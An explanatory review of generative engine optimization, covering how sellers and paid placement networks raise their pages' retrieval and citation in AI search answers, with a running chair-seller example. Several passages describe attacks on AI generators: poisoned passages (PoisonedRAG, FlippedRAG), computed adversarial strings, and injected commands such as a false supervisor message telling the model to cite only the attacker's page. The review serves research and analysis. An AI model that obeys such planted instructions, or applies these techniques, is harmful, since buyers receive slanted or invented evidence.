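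The kind of site also matters. Chen and colleagues sorted the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics into companies' own sites, independent media and social platforms. Independent media made up 65% of Claude's sources and 57% of GPT-4o's, compared with 41% of Google's. Social platforms made up 34% of Google's sources but only 1% of Claude's and 8% of GPT-4o's. A firm that wants to reach Claude's users would do better with a favourable article in a trade magazine than with a thread on Reddit.

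A seller can raise the chance of retrieval by publishing copies of a page. If five pages each have an independent 20% chance of retrieval, the probability that at least one is retrieved is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real copies gain less, because pages with the same wording tend to succeed or fail on the same queries and an engine may remove duplicates. Reworded versions on different sites come closer to that figure, and they look like independent confirmation to a reader.

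### Reranking and the cut-off

The reranker reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the candidates. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test engine and examined how edits affected the reranker's ordering of pages. Pages rose when edits added material that directly answered the question or moved the answer nearer the top. They fell when new material broadened the page beyond the question or pushed the answer down, even if the answer itself was unchanged.

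Text that does well in a keyword match can therefore fail at this step. Kim and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same pages under the same instructions. LLaMA-3.3-70B wrote short texts full of keywords, averaging 296 words. Its version ranked highest of the three 42% of the time in the keyword search, but only 13% of the time after reranking. The share for GPT-5-mini's longer versions rose from 38% to 63%. For a question about useful shortcuts in the text editor Vim, LLaMA's page opened with an unrelated introduction, while GPT-5-mini's began listing shortcuts.

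The engine then keeps only the highest-scoring pages. Suppose it keeps ten, and the tenth scores 0.712 while ErgoChair's page is eleventh with 0.709. A slightly better title that adds 0.004 to ErgoChair's score would put its page into the context and push the other page out. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 5.8% of the rewritten pages fell from tenth place to eleventh.

When a newly retrieved page displaces another, the effect depends as much on the page that was lost as on the new one. In the thirty-test example, a seller could use a new title to replace one unfavourable report with a favourable one, which would multiply an unsuspecting reader's odds by four.

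### When a better-written page is cited less

With round numbers, Martinez's formula for the chance of a citation gives

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{search runs}} \times \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{retrieved}} \times \underbrace{0.50}_{\text{cited if retrieved}} = 0.060.$$

Suppose the firm rewrites the page so that the generator cites it 65% of the time, but the new wording matches fewer queries and retrieval falls to 0.14. The product is now 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.65, or 0.055, so the page gets fewer citations than before despite being more persuasive. To break even, retrieval would have had to stay at about 0.154.

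ErgoChair can influence the first term by choosing which questions to write for. AI Overviews appeared on 51.5% of the everyday queries that Grossman and colleagues took from real users and on 17.4% of the short product searches they took from Amazon. Phrasing a query as a question instead of a string of keywords raised the rate from 76.5% to 86.2%. Whether a search happens also depends on the AI product. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o with an optional search tool never searched, while a version built for search did so 98% of the time. Both got every answer right.

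Most academic research on GEO leaves retrieval out. Wen and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed assume the engine has already retrieved the page, which amounts to setting the middle term to 1. Kim and colleagues built a test engine that drops this assumption. It holds 171,003 web pages, collected through Google for 2,700 queries on nine kinds of topic. BM25 picks 100 passages for each query, a reranker orders them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each query, the researchers chose one page at random from those that had reached the generator and had a language model rewrite it without seeing the query. They put the new version into the index and ran the search again.

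The ten rewriting methods tested include simplifying the language, adding statistics and using more technical terms. Another, AutoGEO, follows rules learned from what generative engines tend to cite. The last column of the table gives the citation rate divided by the share of pages that stayed in the top ten, because only those pages could be cited.

| Version of the page | In top 20 at retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited | Cited, if in top 10 |
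|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Body text rewritten, average of ten methods | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Body text rewritten with AutoGEO | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Title, description, headings and markup rewritten, average | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Both rewritten, average | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Both rewritten, with a method fitted to each stage | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

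Rewriting the body text had much the same effect as in the worked example. Among the body-only rewrites, AutoGEO's pages did best once they reached the generator, but so many dropped out before then that total citations fell by more than a fifth. This was often because the rewrites had replaced ordinary words. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" to "somnolence", terms few people search for. AutoGEO also made pages much longer, so the words that had matched made up a smaller share of the text.

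Rewriting the titles, descriptions and headings, by contrast, put more names and key terms into the fields that the retriever searches, and a page was then more likely to rank near the top at retrieval. The generator still took most of its citations from the body. Kim and colleagues' own method, which treats the fields and the body separately, raised citations from 50% to 58%.

The experiment makes rewriting look worse than it would in practice, because every original page was already in the top ten, so an edit could push it out but not bring it in. Some of the 16% loss after reranking would probably have followed any edit. A fairer test would include pages that started outside the top ten. The last column is biased in favor of rewriting, since the pages that remained were probably stronger to begin with and might have been cited more anyway. The differences between methods are more reliable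 because all the methods were tested in the same way.

The effect of rewriting a page also depends on the retriever. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with embeddings, rewriting the body lowered the share of pages in the top twenty only from 68% to 66%. In a commercial engine that relies heavily on embeddings, changing a page's vocabulary might hurt its chance of being retrieved much less than it does with BM25.

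Some of the rewritten text may have been false. Eight of the ten methods come from the paper by Aggarwal and his co-authors that introduced GEO, and Martinez notes that the statistics and references added in that paper were not strongly tested for truthfulness. Losing ordinary words would hurt an accurate page just as much, but the citation rates may partly reflect invented figures.

Shopping was the only topic on which every method lowered the chance of a citation. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organised for customers, and that rewriting makes their wording less like the casual way people ask for recommendations. ErgoChair may do better to improve the title and leave the rest of its page alone.

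### Genuine pages and planted text

Security researchers have studied the retrieval step for longer than marketers have, usually by planting text. Wen and colleagues take their pairing of retrieval booster and ranking shifter from PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues that adds invented passages to the collection an engine searches. In the simplest version, each passage includes the target question to get it retrieved. Adding five such passages per question to millions of genuine ones produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. This retrieval technique would work equally well on a true page.

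*FlippedRAG* (2025), by Zhuo Chen and colleagues, comes closer to selecting among truths. It studies attacks that try to make answers on controversial topics favour one side. The researchers trained a stand-in for the target's retriever by observing what the target returned, then used it to find short strings of text that would raise the ranking of documents on the favoured side. Altering only a few documents shifted the stance of the answers in the intended direction.

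The strings are planted text that a filter can look for. But the arguments in the documents may be entirely genuine, and the generator's answer favors one side because it received more arguments from that side. A firm that promotes accurate pages with clear titles and common phrasing seeks the same imbalance. Its tools are weaker because it can't compute the best wording from a copy of the retriever, but its pages contain no planted strings for a filter to find.

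### Audits of deployed engines

Unlike test engines, commercial engines change between measurements. They also draw on different pages from one another. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between two systems as the number of pages both returned divided by the number either returned. The overlap was 0.18 for AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 for Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. For the Amazon product searches, no pair exceeded 0.08.

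The gaps are striking because all three systems belong to Google, but ordinary search engines also differ. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's than with those of either Google AI system. Any two systems that rank the whole web seem to return mostly different results in their top ten.

AI search results also change faster than ordinary ones. In 2025, Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on Google Search and five AI search systems, then repeated them about two months later. The two runs shared 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment and scored the overlap between the two lists of sources from 0 to 1, giving more weight to agreement near the top. AI Overviews scored 0.69, Gemini 0.52 and Google Search 0.86. Trivial edits to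 the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", lowered the score for AI Overviews to 0.49 and for Google Search to 0.74. Gemini's score, which was already low, barely changed, at 0.50. The more the sources differed, the more the text of the answers differed.

Kirsten and colleagues asked AI search systems questions that call for a yes, a no or something in between, then repeated them five minutes later. Even with randomness turned down as far as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category. For example, the first AI Overviews answer stated that the Spanish province of Soria doesn't border Navarre, and the second stated that it does. The test doesn't show whether these changes came from the retriever or the generator.

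Over the two months, the topics the answers covered changed much less than the pages they drew on. On average, the AI systems covered about as many topics as the first ten ordinary results did. This is only partly reassuring, because two answers can both discuss a chair's comfort and durability while only one mentions that the seat goes flat.

Grossman and colleagues conclude that this variation makes GEO unreliable, which is true for a firm that wants its page in one particular answer. But ErgoChair sells to thousands of people, so it cares about the share of answers in which its page appears. If reworded titles raised that share from 10% to 15%, ErgoChair would benefit, even though nobody could detect the gain in a single answer. It is not known whether reworded titles can do this on live engines. None of the 45 studies that Martinez surveyed showed a technique that lastingly improves a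 page's chance of retrieval across several engines. The audits also tested models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that their developers have since replaced.

### Questions with few pages

The cut-off gives some protection when a topic is crowded. Thousands of pages discuss the best office chair, and ErgoChair's five would have to outrank nearly all of them. But if a user asks how ErgoChair compares with a small rival, and only four independent pages discuss that, an engine with room for ten pages can take all four and all five of ErgoChair's. The seller then supplies most of the evidence without displacing any independent page.

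Questions that name a product are often like this. Martinez describes Sharma's study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when users named them but mentioned them in only 3.3% of searches for a type of product. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.3%. A small company therefore rarely appears when buyers ask what to consider, but it may be the main source of information about itself once they ask about it by name.

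Sources seem to be more concentrated for lesser-known brands. Chen and colleagues compared 108 questions about pairs of famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, with 108 about specialised ones, such as the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex. For the specialised brands, the AI engines drew on a narrower set of websites, and their sources overlapped slightly more. A good placement on one review site could therefore reach several engines.

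The generator's training also gives it less information about little-known businesses. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank well-known products, such as family cars, and little-known businesses, such as family law firms in Toronto, from retrieved excerpts. They then swapped the names of two candidates throughout the excerpts. The well-known names moved by an average of 2.6 places and the little-known ones by 4.6. Shuffling the order of the excerpts moved the little-known names by almost as much, 4.2 places, so the experiment mainly shows that such rankings are unstable, rather than that the model relies more on the excerpts when its training included little about the candidates. This instability is an opportunity for someone who can influence what the model receives, but the effect is hard to control.

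A single false page can make an AI answer wrong when few other pages address the question. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and an AI Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that he had won. The claim was false, as anyone could confirm the next morning. AI Overviews appeared on only 4.8% of queries that had begun trending in the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. Grossman and colleagues think Google may be limiting them on very recent topics as a deliberate safeguard.

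A product launch leaves the same sort of gap even when no page is false. In the week ErgoChair releases a new model, the pages about it come from the company and from reviewers who have had the chair for a few days. Nobody outside the company has sat on it for a year, so even an engine that retrieved every page would find no independent report of how the foam holds up over that time.

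## Getting a retrieved page cited and recommended

If ErgoChair's page reaches the context, it shares the space with perhaps nine others, and the generator will write only a few paragraphs. Some pages will get several sentences in the answer, some a passing mention and some nothing. Published experiments on what makes the difference have conflicting results, partly because they measure success differently and partly because many of the edits they tested add new facts to a page, which may or may not be true.

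### The experiment that named GEO

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with a citation after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. The questions came from GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 that they assembled from nine sources, including real Bing and Google queries, Oxford essay questions and debate topics. They kept 1,000 of these for testing.

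They tried nine ways of rewriting a page. Three add material: keywords from the query, citations of sources, or quotations. A fourth replaces general description with statistics. The other five make the wording more authoritative, simpler, more fluent, more unusual or more technical.

Their main measure of visibility, the position-adjusted word count, gives a page credit for the words in the sentences that cite it, and more credit for sentences near the top:

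$$\text{visibility}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\; e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the answer, *S*₍c₎ contains those that cite page *c*, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer, and *n* scales that place to the answer's length. Pages that share a citation split the words equally. The scores for one answer are then rescaled to add up to 100.

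In an answer of five equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the page cited first scores 29 and the others score 23, 19, 16 and 13. Since five pages divide 100 points, an average page scores about 20, and the unedited pages in the experiment averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised that average to 27.2, adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and improving the fluency raised it to 24.7. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO technique, lowered it to 17.7.

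The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" comes from the quotations, which raised the page's weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%.

The researchers repeated the test with 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1. Perplexity doesn't let users choose which web pages it reads, so they uploaded the five texts as files and had it answer from those alone. The test therefore covered Perplexity's generator but not its retriever. Aggarwal and colleagues expected their edits to barely harm a page's search ranking, since they left its links and domain name alone. Later experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that this was too optimistic.

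### Facts that nobody checked

The two most successful edits add quotations and statistics, and the paper describes no step for checking that these are real. In one example, a page about Swiss chocolate says the Swiss eat 11 to 12 kilos per person a year. The rewrite credits this figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. In another, an article about robots at work gained the phrase "with a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and its visibility rose by 66%. Aggarwal and colleagues say that such edits add no substantial new information, but a 70% increase is a substantial claim, and the paper doesn't show where GPT-3.5 got it.

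A genuine statistic might work just as well as an invented one, because a generator given only the page has little basis for telling them apart. But a truthful writer has fewer statistics to use. ErgoChair can cite its ten-year frame warranty and perhaps a load test. It doesn't have a survey to support every paragraph, whereas a language model can invent one on request. The gains from unchecked additions are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a truthful writer could achieve by the same method.

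ErgoChair's genuine figures could still mislead. If it surveyed customers after their first week and 92% called the seat comfortable, that number would be accurate and quotable, but it wouldn't measure how the foam holds up after that.

### More words or an earlier mention

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests most of the same edits but measures success by how many places earlier the generator cites a page after the edit. The benchmark has over 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. In three of its six domains (shop products, video games and books), the generator reads about ten descriptions and recommends the best five. In the other three (web questions, news and debates), the generator answers a question from five or more texts.

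They added two edits. "Content improvement" combines the earlier edits, and "LLM guidance" puts a short summary of the document at its top. Only three of the 54 combinations of edit and domain that they count produced a statistically significant gain. (Their results list ten edits in six domains, which would make 60 combinations, but the number of significant gains is still three.) LLM guidance moved shop products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and content improvement moved shop products up by 0.18. No edit helped significantly in question answering. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced GPT-4o-mini as the generator, no edit helped significantly in any domain, and every edit moved shop products down on average.

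Results for individual products varied around these averages. After LLM guidance, 61% of the shop products kept their place, 26% rose and 13% fell. A seller who edits one page is therefore more likely to see the product rise than fall, but still risks losing rank.

A third group, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), has since rerun the original nine edits in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. They used the GEO-bench test questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the generator and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rewriter. The table compares the three sets of results. The first two columns of numbers show visibility after the edit, and the last two show places gained.

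| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues (unedited: 19.3) | Wu and colleagues (unedited: 19.4) | Puerto and colleagues, shop products | Puerto and colleagues, web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | −0.07 | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.5 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
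| Simplify language | 22.0 | 20.9 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3 | 22.1 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | 19.2 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

On the same questions, the gain from adding statistics shrank from 5.9 points to 0.4, and the gain from adding quotations fell by more than half. Improving fluency kept most of its effect. Both the generator and the rewriting model had changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. It suggests that advice to fill pages with statistics is outdated. For debate questions, for which Aggarwal and colleagues especially recommended statistics, Puerto and colleagues found that adding them moved a document down by 0.8 places.

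Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the original paper to its use of word counts. They also say its position-adjusted scores generally fell, but in the published figures those scores rose for eight of the nine edits. Both sets of results can still be right, because a page's position-adjusted score also rises when the page gets more words. In the five-sentence answer above, the page behind the third sentence scores 19. If the generator writes a second sentence about that page directly after the first, the score rises to 32, although the page is still the third one cited.

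Which measure matters more depends on what the reader wants. A buyer who asks for the five best chairs will care about the order. Someone who asks whether ErgoChair's seat is any good will be influenced by how the answer describes it, and a page that supplies a third of the text has a large effect on that description.

### First in line

The most effective change that Puerto and colleagues tested was moving a document to the top of the context without editing its text. The generator then cited shop products 2.77 places earlier on average, nearly eight times the gain from the best edit. The gain was 1.60 places for books and 0.87 for web questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Second place in the context also helped in most domains, while lower positions did harm.

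ErgoChair can't directly set the order of pages in the generator's context, but that order usually comes from the retriever's ranking. The clear titles and common phrasing that get a page retrieved may therefore also help it get cited, by placing it nearer the top of the context. Puerto and colleagues conclude that GEO will complement SEO rather than replace it.

### Relevance, credibility and independence

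A careful reader of ten pages about a chair would give more weight to an independent test than to a sales page. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, examined whether language models weigh evidence similarly. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing for each answer. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and asked it to choose using only those texts, presenting each pair in both orders.

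The researchers scored each paragraph by its win rate, the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. If a "yes" paragraph was paired with six "no" paragraphs in both orders and the model answered "yes" in nine of the twelve contests, its win rate was 75%. They then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed relative to a neutral edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

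Relevance to the question mattered most. One successful edit put a line at the top saying that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself. This raised the win rate substantially without adding evidence for either side. Features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a confident tone, made no difference or did slight harm. The models tested included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2.

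Wan and colleagues removed each page's address and date, so the models could judge credibility only from the wording. This limits how far the results apply to web search, because the experiment didn't test how a generator treats a paragraph it knows comes from Consumer Reports.

They also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, but the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. If Alice asks a chatbot why it recommended ErgoChair, its explanation may be similarly unreliable.

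Newer models can give much more weight to a source's track record, at least when they are told what it is. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often. They then swapped only the two track records, so a model that relies on them should change its choice.

GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time, a swing of 100 percentage points. The swing was 88 points for Kimi K2.6, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. When asked, all four could identify the more reliable source at least 98% of the time, so the ability to recognize a better source is evidently separate from the ability to act on that knowledge.

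The ranking of models was quite different when the researchers varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. Publishing five reworded versions of the same praise might therefore help a seller more with one model than with another. The order of presentation shifted the choices of some smaller open models by about 40 points, but had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. The large advantage of first place that Puerto and colleagues measured on two small models from 2024 may therefore be smaller in current engines.

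These scenarios differ greatly from a search for chairs, because Zhang and colleagues wrote each source's record into the text, whereas a retrieved web page seldom states how often its publisher has been right. The study shows that some generators could discount an unreliable seller if they had that information. It is still unknown whether they do so with ordinary web pages.

### Rules learned from the engines

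Wu and colleagues also developed AutoGEO, the rule-based rewriting method that Kim and colleagues tested. For each of thousands of training questions, AutoGEO selects the two pages whose visibility in the answer differed most, and a language model suggests why one was more visible. Further steps condense and merge these explanations and discard the unclear ones, leaving 11 to 17 rules, depending on the generator and the set of questions. A second model then receives a page, the rules, and an instruction to make the page as visible as possible.

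AutoGEO's rewrites raised visibility far more than the nine older edits did. On GEO-bench, average visibility rose from 19.4 to 34.9. On a set of research questions, it rose from 20.2 to 43.8 with Gemini as the generator. It reached 35.5 with GPT-4o-mini, which started slightly lower, and 30.5 with Claude 3 Haiku. On shopping questions with Gemini, it rose from 18.3 to 34.1. These results apply only if the rewritten page stays in the context, and Kim and colleagues found that AutoGEO's pages often didn't.

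Most of the rules match what a good editor would want: the main conclusion first, a logical structure, clear language, specific evidence, credible sources and full coverage of the topic. The list for shopping questions adds exact specifications, pros and cons, and balance "where applicable". These rules do not establish that generators reward honest, informative pages. They began as a language model's guesses about another model's preferences, and Wan and colleagues' result gives a reason to doubt such explanations. Each rule did raise visibility when used alone, but the rewriting model was also instructed to maximize visibility by any effective technique.

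A company can also easily satisfy a rule about balance without giving a balanced account. ErgoChair could list as a drawback that the chair comes in only three colours, which is true and makes the page look even-handed but does the company very little harm.

In one published example, AutoGEO rewrote the introduction to a list of ideas for a five-minute speech about euthanasia. The original contains no definition of euthanasia and no argument for or against it. AutoGEO's version has both, along with remarks on autonomy, coercion and the medical profession. The additions are reasonable, but they came from the rewriting model, not from the page. Part of the gain in visibility may be due to the generator now having something to cite. A firm that applied the same method to a thin product page would have to check every addition, and might find that the model had supplied missing information about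 durability itself.

Wu and colleagues report that their method raises visibility without making the engine's answers worse, and they call it cooperative for that reason. They had a language model grade the answers on whether they contained the key points of a reference answer without contradicting them, whether the citations were present and correct, and how clear and insightful the text was. With Gemini and research questions, most grades stayed level or rose slightly. With Claude 3 Haiku, the share of correct citations fell from 96.5% to 85.0%, so the claim does not hold for every generator.

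More importantly, the grades would not reflect what happened to Alice. Every sentence in her answer has a citation that supports it, and the text is clear. Only a comparison with a reference answer that mentioned the foam could reveal that hers left it out. The shopping questions, where sellers have the most to gain, had no reference answers, so this comparison was impossible.

Raising one page's visibility also reduces the visibility of the others. When the rewritten page rose from 20 points to 44, the other four each fell from about 20 to about 14. In a 100-word answer, that drop could remove the one sentence with an independent test's finding that the seat goes flat.

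### Text aimed at the model

Security researchers have shown that sellers could influence recommendations with text that gives buyers no information. Puerto and colleagues review several such studies. In 2024, Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju described ten fictitious coffee machines to a language model and tried to promote two of them. They searched by computer for a string of text that would make the model begin its answer with a product when added to that product's description. The string doesn't need to include a false claim about the coffee machine or a readable instruction. But it works through its effect on the model's calculations, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of persuasive writing. Tang and colleagues later developed a version designed to escape detection.

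Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) used readable instructions instead. They adapted a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards so that a program could write commands to the generator and improve them by trial and error, without access to the model's internals. They tested it on about a thousand products in five categories. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr (ICLR 2025) wrote their commands by hand. They called these preference manipulation attacks, meaning text written to make a model choose the attacker's item over its competitors. They tested them on 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news, and some of the inserted text worked by discrediting rival pages. Both methods depend on instructions to the model, and a false accusation against a competitor also adds a falsehood.

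Puerto and colleagues point out that most of this work used small collections in one or two domains, which is enough to show that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed on ordinary pages.

Wu and colleagues compared AutoGEO with two attacks modelled on those of Nestaas and colleagues. One used a false message to the generator that a supervisor had ruled out every page except the attacker's, and the other used a false warning that the rival pages contained planted errors. On the research questions, the attacks raised visibility from 20.2 to about 31, compared with 43.8 for AutoGEO's ordinary prose.

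Both attacks told the generator to answer from the attacker's page alone, and it would have scored 100 if it had always complied. If the generator either followed the command completely or ignored it, it complied in about one answer in seven. The researchers tested their own versions of the attacks on one small model, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the comparison suggests that a seller may have little reason to risk an obvious violation when a polite rewrite works better.

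### When the rivals do the same

Most experiments edit one page and leave its competitors unchanged, but real sellers copy whatever seems to work. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also rewrote all five retrieved pages at once. When they added citations of sources to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115% more visible on average, while the top page lost 30% of its visibility. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. The researchers saw this as good news for small publishers, who struggle to get the links that raise a page's rank in ordinary search.

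That reading assumes the fifth page belongs to someone who deserves more attention. It could equally belong to a retailer, while the top page could be a careful test that had earned its links. The experiment shows the edits weaken the influence of Google's ranking, and whether this helps the reader depends on how good that ranking was.

Puerto and colleagues increased the number of adopters from one document in ten to all ten. With LLM guidance, a lone adopter among the shop products rose about a third of a place in the ranking. The average gain shrank as others joined in, and was close to zero once everyone had. Much of this is arithmetic, since one document can rise only if another falls. Nestaas and colleagues found a worse outcome for hidden attacks, a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller has a reason to attack whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had.

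Competition among honest optimizers can change what readers are told even if the ranking returns to what it was. If ten sellers each rewrite their pages to dwell on strengths, the generator has ten pages that are more flattering than before to work from, and a measure based on rank would not detect the change.

Not everyone will optimize their pages. Someone who spent a year testing chairs for a hobby site earns nothing from an extra citation and is unlikely to pay for a rewrite. As long as sellers optimize and testers don't, sellers will on average gain citations that testers lose.

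### What true content achieves by itself

ErgoChair's firm wants to know what it can achieve without inventing anything. Much of the evidence doesn't help answer that question. The attacks depend on computed strings, commands or false accusations. The gains from quotations, citations and statistics come from additions that nobody verified, and AutoGEO's rewrites mix better presentation with new content. Even Puerto and colleagues' content improvement, which raised shop products slightly, involves added claims. In their example, a gaming keyboard's plain list of features becomes a pitch with "Unmatched Performance and Durability" in a heading.

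The remaining effects are smaller, and some are well supported. A true page can get the full benefit of being placed earlier in the context, because moving it changes none of its text. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the line stating that a paragraph was about the question was true, and a seller can do nearly the same thing by using the buyer's question as a heading. More fluent wording raised visibility by 5.4 points in the first GEO experiment and by 4.3 in the rerun, but it barely changed the order of citation. Neither study reports checking that the polished text kept its meaning. A summary at the top of the page, which restates its content, helped in two of six domains and with only one of two generators.

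All of these results concern how much a generator uses a page. None of the three rewriting studies compared a page that admits a defect with the same page without the admission. This would be simple to test by putting each version of ErgoChair's page into the same context many times and counting the answers that mention the foam.

If ErgoChair's page was the only one that mentioned the problem, omitting it there will almost certainly keep it out of the answer, because a generator that stays faithful to its pages has no other source for it. The page then only has to be visible enough to be used, and it needn't be persuasive. If one of the other nine pages reports a year of daily use, the two texts compete for space in the answer. ErgoChair's firm can improve its page's chances with a clearer heading, smoother sentences and a higher place in the context, all without writing anything false.

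## Paid placements and their reach in deployed AI search

The firm that ErgoChair hired is one of many agencies that sell these techniques. The people who know most about the trade are also the ones selling the service, so it is hard to establish what clients get for their money.

### From the client's payment to the answer

Christopher Mims described one American method in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished. Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, writes what he calls a "brand authority statement", a line praising a client, and places it on at least ten websites, most of which belong to his other clients. To promote a hot tub, he might have several company blogs describe it as "highest-rated for sciatica". If hardly anyone has rated hot tubs for sciatica, a few favorable ratings could make that claim true.

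Bailyn has a commercial interest in his explanation of why this works, but he also admits a failure. A client wanted ChatGPT to stop saying the company was from China, and Bailyn couldn't get it to stop because major news outlets had already reported the company's origin.

A placement is an article that promotes a paying client, usually without an advertising label. Chinese agencies often publish placements through accounts they control on platforms where anyone can post. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 providers. Chinese firms advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $1,130 a month, and English-language firms from $29 to $2,500 a month.

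The researchers also bought the cheapest service they could find, for $14. Posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication, they gave the agency a made-up research topic. Within 28 minutes of payment, the agency had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later Doubao, an AI search engine run by ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated invented terms from it. No engine had produced those terms before the purchase. This shows that paid posts can get invented content into an AI search answer, but a single purchase can't show how often that happens.

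### Finding the accounts

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of such an operation. The researchers, from UCLA and Georgia Tech, mapped a network on three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, owned by Baidu's rival Qihoo 360.

Paid placements are hard to identify because each looks like an ordinary article and there is no public list of the accounts that sell them. They can be traced through the client's name, which every placement has to include. Ordinary articles about the same obscure brand rarely appear on several accounts on the same day. Tang and colleagues first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial agency. Their tool, GEOHunter, collected the other articles from the accounts that published these two, used a language model to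 pick out likely client names from the titles, and searched the platforms for those names to find more accounts.

GEOHunter accepted an account into the network if it had posted in 2025 or later and showed at least one of these signs:

- it promoted two or more clients;
- it shared a title, or nearly the same title, with another account promoting the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so.

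The researchers took new client names from the accepted accounts and repeated the cycle until searches on each platform turned up few new accounts. They ended with 3,755 accounts. After collecting article histories for about half of them and excluding genuine news outlets, they had 1,985 accounts and 466,357 placements to analyse.

These placements are inferred, because the only articles that Tang and colleagues know someone paid for are the two they ordered. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers identified the rest from the form of the title, a trained text classifier or the account's record. A human reviewer agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles.

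Tang and colleagues' check on the accounts gives little evidence that GEOHunter can tell network accounts from ordinary ones. A reviewer assessed 72 accounts without seeing GEOHunter's signals and found that 92% of those GEOHunter had accepted belonged to the network. But the reviewer placed 65 of the 72 in the network, so accepting every account would have scored 90%. GEOHunter also accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, so some of the 1,985 may belong to people with no part in the operation. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues estimate that they found only about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that name searches could reach.

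The evidence that many accounts work together is stronger. On Bilibili, when an account promoted a niche client, another account usually did so in the same week. The median overlap was 61.5% of weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers randomly shifted each account's weeks. They also found 363 pairs of accounts that repeatedly used the same titles on different platforms, with a median delay of 32 minutes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

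### Articles with almost no readers

Prior studies of Chinese search spam found that it mostly promoted gambling, pornography, counterfeits and the like. This network promotes cat food, bicycles, liver pills and exam courses, and 96% of its placements for niche clients are for ordinary commerce. Its accounts often have names that suggest a news outlet or a professional, and they mix placements with reposted news. On Bilibili, the median account has nine followers. One account with three followers had published 915 placements for 44 clients, and Metaso, a Chinese AI search engine, cited it in answer to a question about private hospitals.

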